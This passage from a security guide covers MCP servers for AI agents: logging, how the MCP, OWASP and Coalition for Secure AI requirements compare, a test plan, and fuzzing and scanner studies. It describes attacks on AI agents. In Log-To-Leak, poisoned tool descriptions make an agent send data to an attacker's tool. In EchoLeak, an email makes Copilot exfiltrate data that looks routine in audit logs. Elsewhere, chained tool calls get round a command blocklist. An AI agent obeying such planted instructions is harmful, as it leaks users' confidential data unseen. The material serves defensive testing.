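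Some attacks are visible only in the host's log or at a gateway that all calls pass through. In *Log-To-Leak* (2026), a poisoned tool description makes the agent call an attacker's logging tool after it has finished the user's task. The attack's success rate ranged from 62.64% to 100% across 18 combinations of model and server. In 16 of them, the task completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points, so users might not notice the attack. The extra call goes to a different server, so it would appear in the host's log but not in Server C's.

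### Missing and misleading logs

A sudden drop in log volume while people are working is a warning sign, and so is a bill for calls that don't appear in the log. The agency can also compare counts. If the case-data service received 412 requests from server C in an hour and server C's log shows only 397, 15 requests need an explanation. On a server that gets few calls, writing a test record every minute lets the agency tell a lack of calls from a broken log.

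An attack can look like normal activity even in complete logs. In June 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker use a crafted email to make the assistant send out company data without any action by the user. According to Bishop Fox, the theft looked like routine Copilot activity in the standard audit logs.

Bishop Fox's own full log also omits some information. It records that someone used a debugging tool but not what the tool revealed. Another tool resets passwords and writes the temporary passwords to a separate, unprotected file. Reviewers should therefore check what each tool writes outside the main log.

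In the case of claimant 1182, server C's record correctly names caseworker 417 even if hidden instructions caused the call. The agency shouldn't discipline the caseworker on that record alone. It also needs the host's log to see what the agent had read and the approval record to see what the caseworker confirmed.

The agency can run a drill, which OWASP recommends, to find gaps in its logs before a real incident. One employee makes a harmless change to a test case through an agent, and another tries to reconstruct the change from the logs alone. If the second employee can't find the original request, the server's version or the approver, the agency knows which field to add.

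## Applying the standards and testing a server

Suppose a supplier offers the agency a new version of server C and says it "complies with MCP and OWASP". Before relying on this claim, the agency has to find out what those documents require, whether they are mandatory, and how the running server behaves.

### Which rules are binding

| Kind of document | Examples | Who has to follow it | If a server falls short |
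|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol specification | MCP's July 2026 revision | Developers who claim to conform | Other programs may refuse to work with it |
| An organisation's own rules | Maryland's tiers, Defra's trial rules | Staff and contractors | The organisation can refuse approval |
| Government advice | The NSA's guide | Nobody, unless another rule adopts it | No direct consequence |
| Industry guides | OWASP, Coalition for Secure AI | Nobody, unless a contract adopts them | No direct consequence |

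The agency can make an industry guide binding by putting it in the supplier's contract. The contract should name the document, its version and the individual controls, because OWASP has published more than one document about MCP.

A server that breaks a capitalised MUST in the MCP specification doesn't conform. Developers may depart from a SHOULD if they have a good reason and understand the consequences. Stacklok's *The MCP Security Checklist* cites one rule of each kind for servers that use sessions, a feature the July 2026 revision removed. These servers MUST NOT use sessions for authentication and SHOULD tie session identifiers to the user. An older server that ignored the second rule would still conform, even if one user could take over another's session.

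Some of MCP's MUST requirements are conditional. The token rules, for example, apply only to servers that use MCP's optional authorization. Stacklok wrongly describes OAuth as mandatory for remote servers. The Coalition for Secure AI lists optional authentication and the lack of standardised audit logging among MCP's weaknesses. A copy of server C with no login and no audit log could therefore conform to MCP.

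The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may eventually provide requirements with more force, because federal agencies already have to use its catalogue of security controls. According to Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative began in February 2026, but starting an initiative doesn't create requirements. NIST also writes control overlays, which adapt the catalogue to a particular kind of system. Before citing an overlay or a NIST document on agent identity in a contract, an agency should check whether it is a draft or final.

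### What the industry guides recommend

OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* (2026) came out on 16 February for architects, platform engineers and developers. According to Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide*, it ends with a five-point minimum:

- OAuth for remote servers, with short-lived tokens and central enforcement of access rules;
- full isolation between users and sessions, with limits on resources;
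- signed, pinned and formally approved tools;
- schema checks on all messages, inputs and outputs;
- hardened deployment, with secrets in a vault and comprehensive logs.

Bastion points out that MCP has no built-in way to sign tool definitions, so an operator would have to build one. It also finds little advice in the guide for organisations that use servers they didn't write. The guide is therefore more useful to the supplier of server C than to a company that connects to somebody else's server.

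OWASP's MCP Top 10 lists ten risks: exposed secrets, permissions that grow over time, tool poisoning, tampered dependencies, command injection, prompt injection, weak authentication and authorization, missing logs, unapproved servers and context shared too widely. The list is in beta and pilot testing, the third of five phases, and its wording varies between sources. OWASP's project page calls the sixth risk "Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads", while Nordic APIs' *Guide to the OWASP MCP Top 10* calls it "Intent Flow Subversion".

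The Coalition for Secure AI's board approved its paper in January 2026, although the text is still marked "draft". It lists seven threats that are specific to MCP, eight that MCP changes or amplifies, and 19 conventional ones, so more than half would be familiar to anyone who secures web services.

Two of the coalition's recommendations would strengthen server C's login. With proof of possession, the client signs a short proof for each request with a private key, so a thief who copied only the access token couldn't use it. Rich Authorization Requests let a token cover a specific action or record instead of a general scope. For example, the agency could issue a token that allows one change to case 1182 instead of one that grants `cases:write`.

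The coalition also writes that organisations "must" run MCP servers in trusted execution environments, although its paper is voluntary guidance. These environments are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read. A client can use remote attestation to verify which code is running there before it sends any data. This would give consumers of remote servers a check that hashes of tool descriptions can't provide, but it wouldn't fix a flaw in the code and would be excessive for server A.

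### Comparing the guides control by control

| Control | MCP specification | OWASP's guide | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Optional | OAuth for every remote server | Required between a client and a remote single-tenant server |
| Tokens | Only for the named server; never passed on | Never passed on; expire within minutes | Never passed on; short-lived, with proof of possession |
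| Inputs | Servers must validate them | Schemas and size limits | Lists of allowed values at every trust boundary |
| Tool changes | Allowed without new approval | Signature, pinned version and approval | Signed code and pinned dependencies |
| Secrets | Local servers should take them from their environment | Vault; never environment variables | Keychain or secrets manager for the client's tokens |
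| Isolation | Clients should sandbox local servers | Minimal container without administrator rights | Sandbox; a container alone isn't a strong boundary |
| Audit logs | Not required of servers | Every action | Tool calls, parameters and prompts, at every layer |

None of these documents sets requirements by data class. OWASP mainly distinguishes between local and remote servers, and the coalition distinguishes between local, single-tenant and multi-tenant servers. The coalition comes closest to such a requirement when it warns that an all-local arrangement may not provide enough isolation for production systems with sensitive data.

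Server A would fail OWASP's minimum because it has no login, although anyone may read its figures. The statistics office should record this as a justified exception and keep the other controls. Maryland's tiers and the NSA's data zones take account of the data, but neither is a full list of technical controls. Ecosyste.ms' voluntary *MCP Server Security Standard* combines the two approaches, with 24 controls and four levels. Operators choose a level according to risk.

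OWASP's ban on keeping secrets in environment variables conflicts with MCP's advice for local servers. As a compromise, Nordic APIs suggests storing the secret in a vault and putting it in the environment only when the server starts. This keeps the secret out of configuration files, though the user's other programs may still be able to read it.

Both guides were written before sessions were removed in July 2026, so a reviewer of a current server should apply their advice on session isolation to state handles, stored tokens and caches.

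### A test plan for servers A and C

FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist* suggests a test for each item in OWASP's minimum, and Stacklok gives similar tests. The plan below adapts several of these tests, but the expected result has to depend on the data. For example, FlowHunt expects a remote server to refuse a caller without a token, but server A should answer one.

The agency should test a copy of server C that holds records of invented claimants. Each record should contain a unique phrase, so that testers can search replies, logs and caches for leaked text.

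A refusal is good evidence only if the tester knows what caused it. To check the audience rule, for example, the tester first uses a token at the meeting-room server that it was issued for. If it works there, the tester immediately sends it to server C with an ordinary `read_case` call:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: cases.agency.example
Authorization: Bearer MEETING_ROOM_TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
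Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_case
```

Server C should reply `401 Unauthorized`. Without the first step, an expired token could produce the same reply and hide a missing audience check. The token should also have the `cases:read` scope, because server C might otherwise reject it for lacking that scope.

| Control on server C | Check | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
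| Login | Call `read_case` without a token | 401 | Case data |
| Audience | Present the meeting-room token | 401 | Case data |
| Expiry | Use a token, wait until it expires and use it again | 401 on the second call | The second call works |
| Scope | Call `update_case` with only `cases:read` | 403 that names `cases:write` | A pending change appears |
| Record access | Request a colleague's case, then a case that doesn't exist | The same error twice | Case data or two different errors |
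| User separation | Have two caseworkers open different cases at the same time, many times | Each sees only their own phrases | One receives the other's phrase |
| State handles | Send one caseworker's form identifier with another's token | Refusal | The form opens |
| Arguments | Add a `caseworker_id` to `list_my_cases` | Error | The server accepts the call |
| Headers | Name `read_case` in the header and `update_case` in the body | Error | A pending change appears |
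| Approval | Request a new bank account and don't approve it | The old account stays in use | The new account becomes active |
| Secrets | Disconnect the test database and call a tool | A short error | A connection string in the reply or log |
| Audit log | Search for the test calls by trace ID | One complete record per call | A missing call, user or version |
| Drift | Change one character in a tool's description | The gateway withholds the tool | The model receives the new text |

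Stacklok also recommends revoking a token and checking that the next call with it fails. This test suits server C only if the server checks each token with the login service instead of just verifying its signature.

Server A needs fewer tests, and its first one has the opposite result:

| Control on server A | Check | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Call `get_statistic` without a token | The published figure | A request to log in |
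| Data limit | Use the server's database account to read a survey return | Permission denied | A survey return, which means that A isn't a public-data server |
| Read-only account | Use the same account to change a figure in a test table | Permission denied | The figure changes |
| SSRF | Give the download tool an internal test address, then an allowed address that redirects there | Two refusals | The test machine records a connection |
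| Arguments | Put a database command in `region` | Error | Extra rows or a database error message |
| Overload | Exceed the limit from one address while calling normally from another | Only the first caller is blocked | Both calls fail, or neither does |
| Drift | Change one character in a tool's description | The consumer's gateway withholds the tool | The model receives the new text |

For the SSRF test, the tester has to check both the tool's reply and whether the internal machine received a request, because a tool can return an error after sending the forbidden request.

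### The study of 253 flaws

A test plan covers only the failures its author thought of. Fuzzing, in which software sends a program many unusual inputs, can find others. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, October 2026) reported 253 verified flaws affecting 343 tools on 118 open-source MCP servers. There are fewer flaws than tools because one mistake in shared code can affect several tools.

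The researchers' program, also called ToFu, works as follows:

1. A language model reads a tool's description and arguments. It selects relevant checks from a fixed collection and writes the first test inputs. If an argument is "a file within the workspace", for example, the model should select a check for access to files elsewhere.
2. A fuzzer varies the inputs for 60 seconds per tool while keeping their format valid. For 34 servers, the researchers also ran a 24-hour test.
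3. The program looks for violations. With Python tools, it can observe which files they open and which addresses they contact. With JavaScript tools, it relies mainly on whether the tool accepts an input that it should reject.
4. People reproduce each suspected flaw, read the code and consider what the server is meant to do.

The language model doesn't determine whether a tool is vulnerable. ToFu flagged 508 possible flaws. The reviewers rejected 103 (20%) as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253.

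| Type of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Reflected output: the tool returns an attacker's text without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Path traversal: the tool reaches files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Log injection: an attacker's text can add false lines to a log | 58 |
| SSRF | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | 5 |
| Operating-system command injection | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the flaws. Their harm depends on which program later displays the output or reads the log. The path traversal flaws are more worrying for a server that runs on a machine with confidential files.

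The 118 vulnerable servers are 43% of the 273 in the main comparison, but the share among all MCP servers may differ. The researchers started with 13,875 records and kept Python and JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars. Of these, 1,404 offered at least one tool, but only 273 could run properly in the test environment. Many of the others needed a login or an outside service, as server C does. The sample is therefore weak evidence about servers with sensitive data, and the researchers didn't sort their results by data class.

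The study shows that at least 118 of the 1,404 projects with tools (8.4%) had a verified flaw, even if every untested project was safe. Dividing the 343 affected tools by the 3,405 on the 273 servers would be misleading, because each full run executed only about 1,500 tools.

The tests could also damage the machine that ran them. One server deleted files outside its workspace, and another started processes without limit. Operators should therefore fuzz a server only in a sandbox, with no real credentials.

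### What scanners, live tests and reviewers miss

Code scanners are quick to run, but many of their warnings are wrong. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on the same 100 servers. The researchers counted a warning as confirmed only if an analyst could reproduce the reported effect on an isolated machine.

| Method | Warnings | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
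|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, a rule-based scanner | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's LLM-based scanner | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model reading the code | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP, the researchers' own scanner | 150 | 124 | 83% |

Some unconfirmed warnings may be correct, because the analysts couldn't always provide the login or storage service that a server needed. Although a high share of SCAN-MCP's warnings were confirmed, it missed 43 confirmed flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found and 44 that the language model found.

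SCAN-MCP was best at finding flaws that involve several tools. One server, for example, has a tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones such as `rm`. An attacker can write the blocked command into a script with the first tool and run the script with the second. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 such chains on nine servers. When they called only the last tool in each chain, none of the attacks worked. ToFu tests one call at a time, so it could miss these flaws. A test plan for a server with such tools needs to include sequences of calls as well as single calls.

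Scanners that look for malicious servers can perform even worse. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on sessions from an experiment with tampered servers. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others, so its warnings did not distinguish between them. In this test it read only the list of tools, so it missed reworded instructions and changes in the code. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), mcp-scan detected only four of 120 malicious servers that the researchers had built. That result is more than a year old, but OWASP's guide still recommends running mcp-scan before each release.

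A scanner can also have a low miss rate for the narrow set of flaws it looks for. Kraishan inspected 120 files that had produced no warnings and found such a flaw in only two.

| Method | What it does well | What it misses | Measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code scanning | Examines code that a test can't reach | The running server's settings; often, chains of tools | Between 17% and 81% of warnings unconfirmed, leaving out Cisco's two |
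| Live testing | Shows what the server actually does | Code behind a missing login; flaws that depend on exact timing | 20% of ToFu's suspected flaws rejected |
| Human review | Judges whether a function is intended and who may use it | Details in long code or descriptions | Not measured in these studies, which use human judgement as the reference |

Live testing isn't fully repeatable either. Three runs of ToFu each produced about 430 suspected flaws, but only 342 appeared in all three. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe. Code scanning can't detect differences between the published code and the deployed server. Padilla attributes these differences to version changes, added wrappers and the operator's own settings.

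Human judgement is necessary when a tool's intended function is dangerous. VIPER-MCP, another testing program in the ToFu comparison, reported an exploit in a tool that runs AppleScript because it got the tool to run a script. Running scripts is the tool's purpose, so the operator has to decide whether an agent should have it at all. A scanner also can't detect that caseworker 417 lacks permission to open case 1183 unless somebody gives it the agency's access rules.

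For server A, the statistics office can scan the code and run the SSRF tests automatically before each release, and have a person review any new tool or credential. For server C, the agency should also have a person review every code change and run the full test plan before deployment. If server C accepts the meeting-room token, the release should stay offline until the supplier fixes the audience check, even if the scanner finds nothing.
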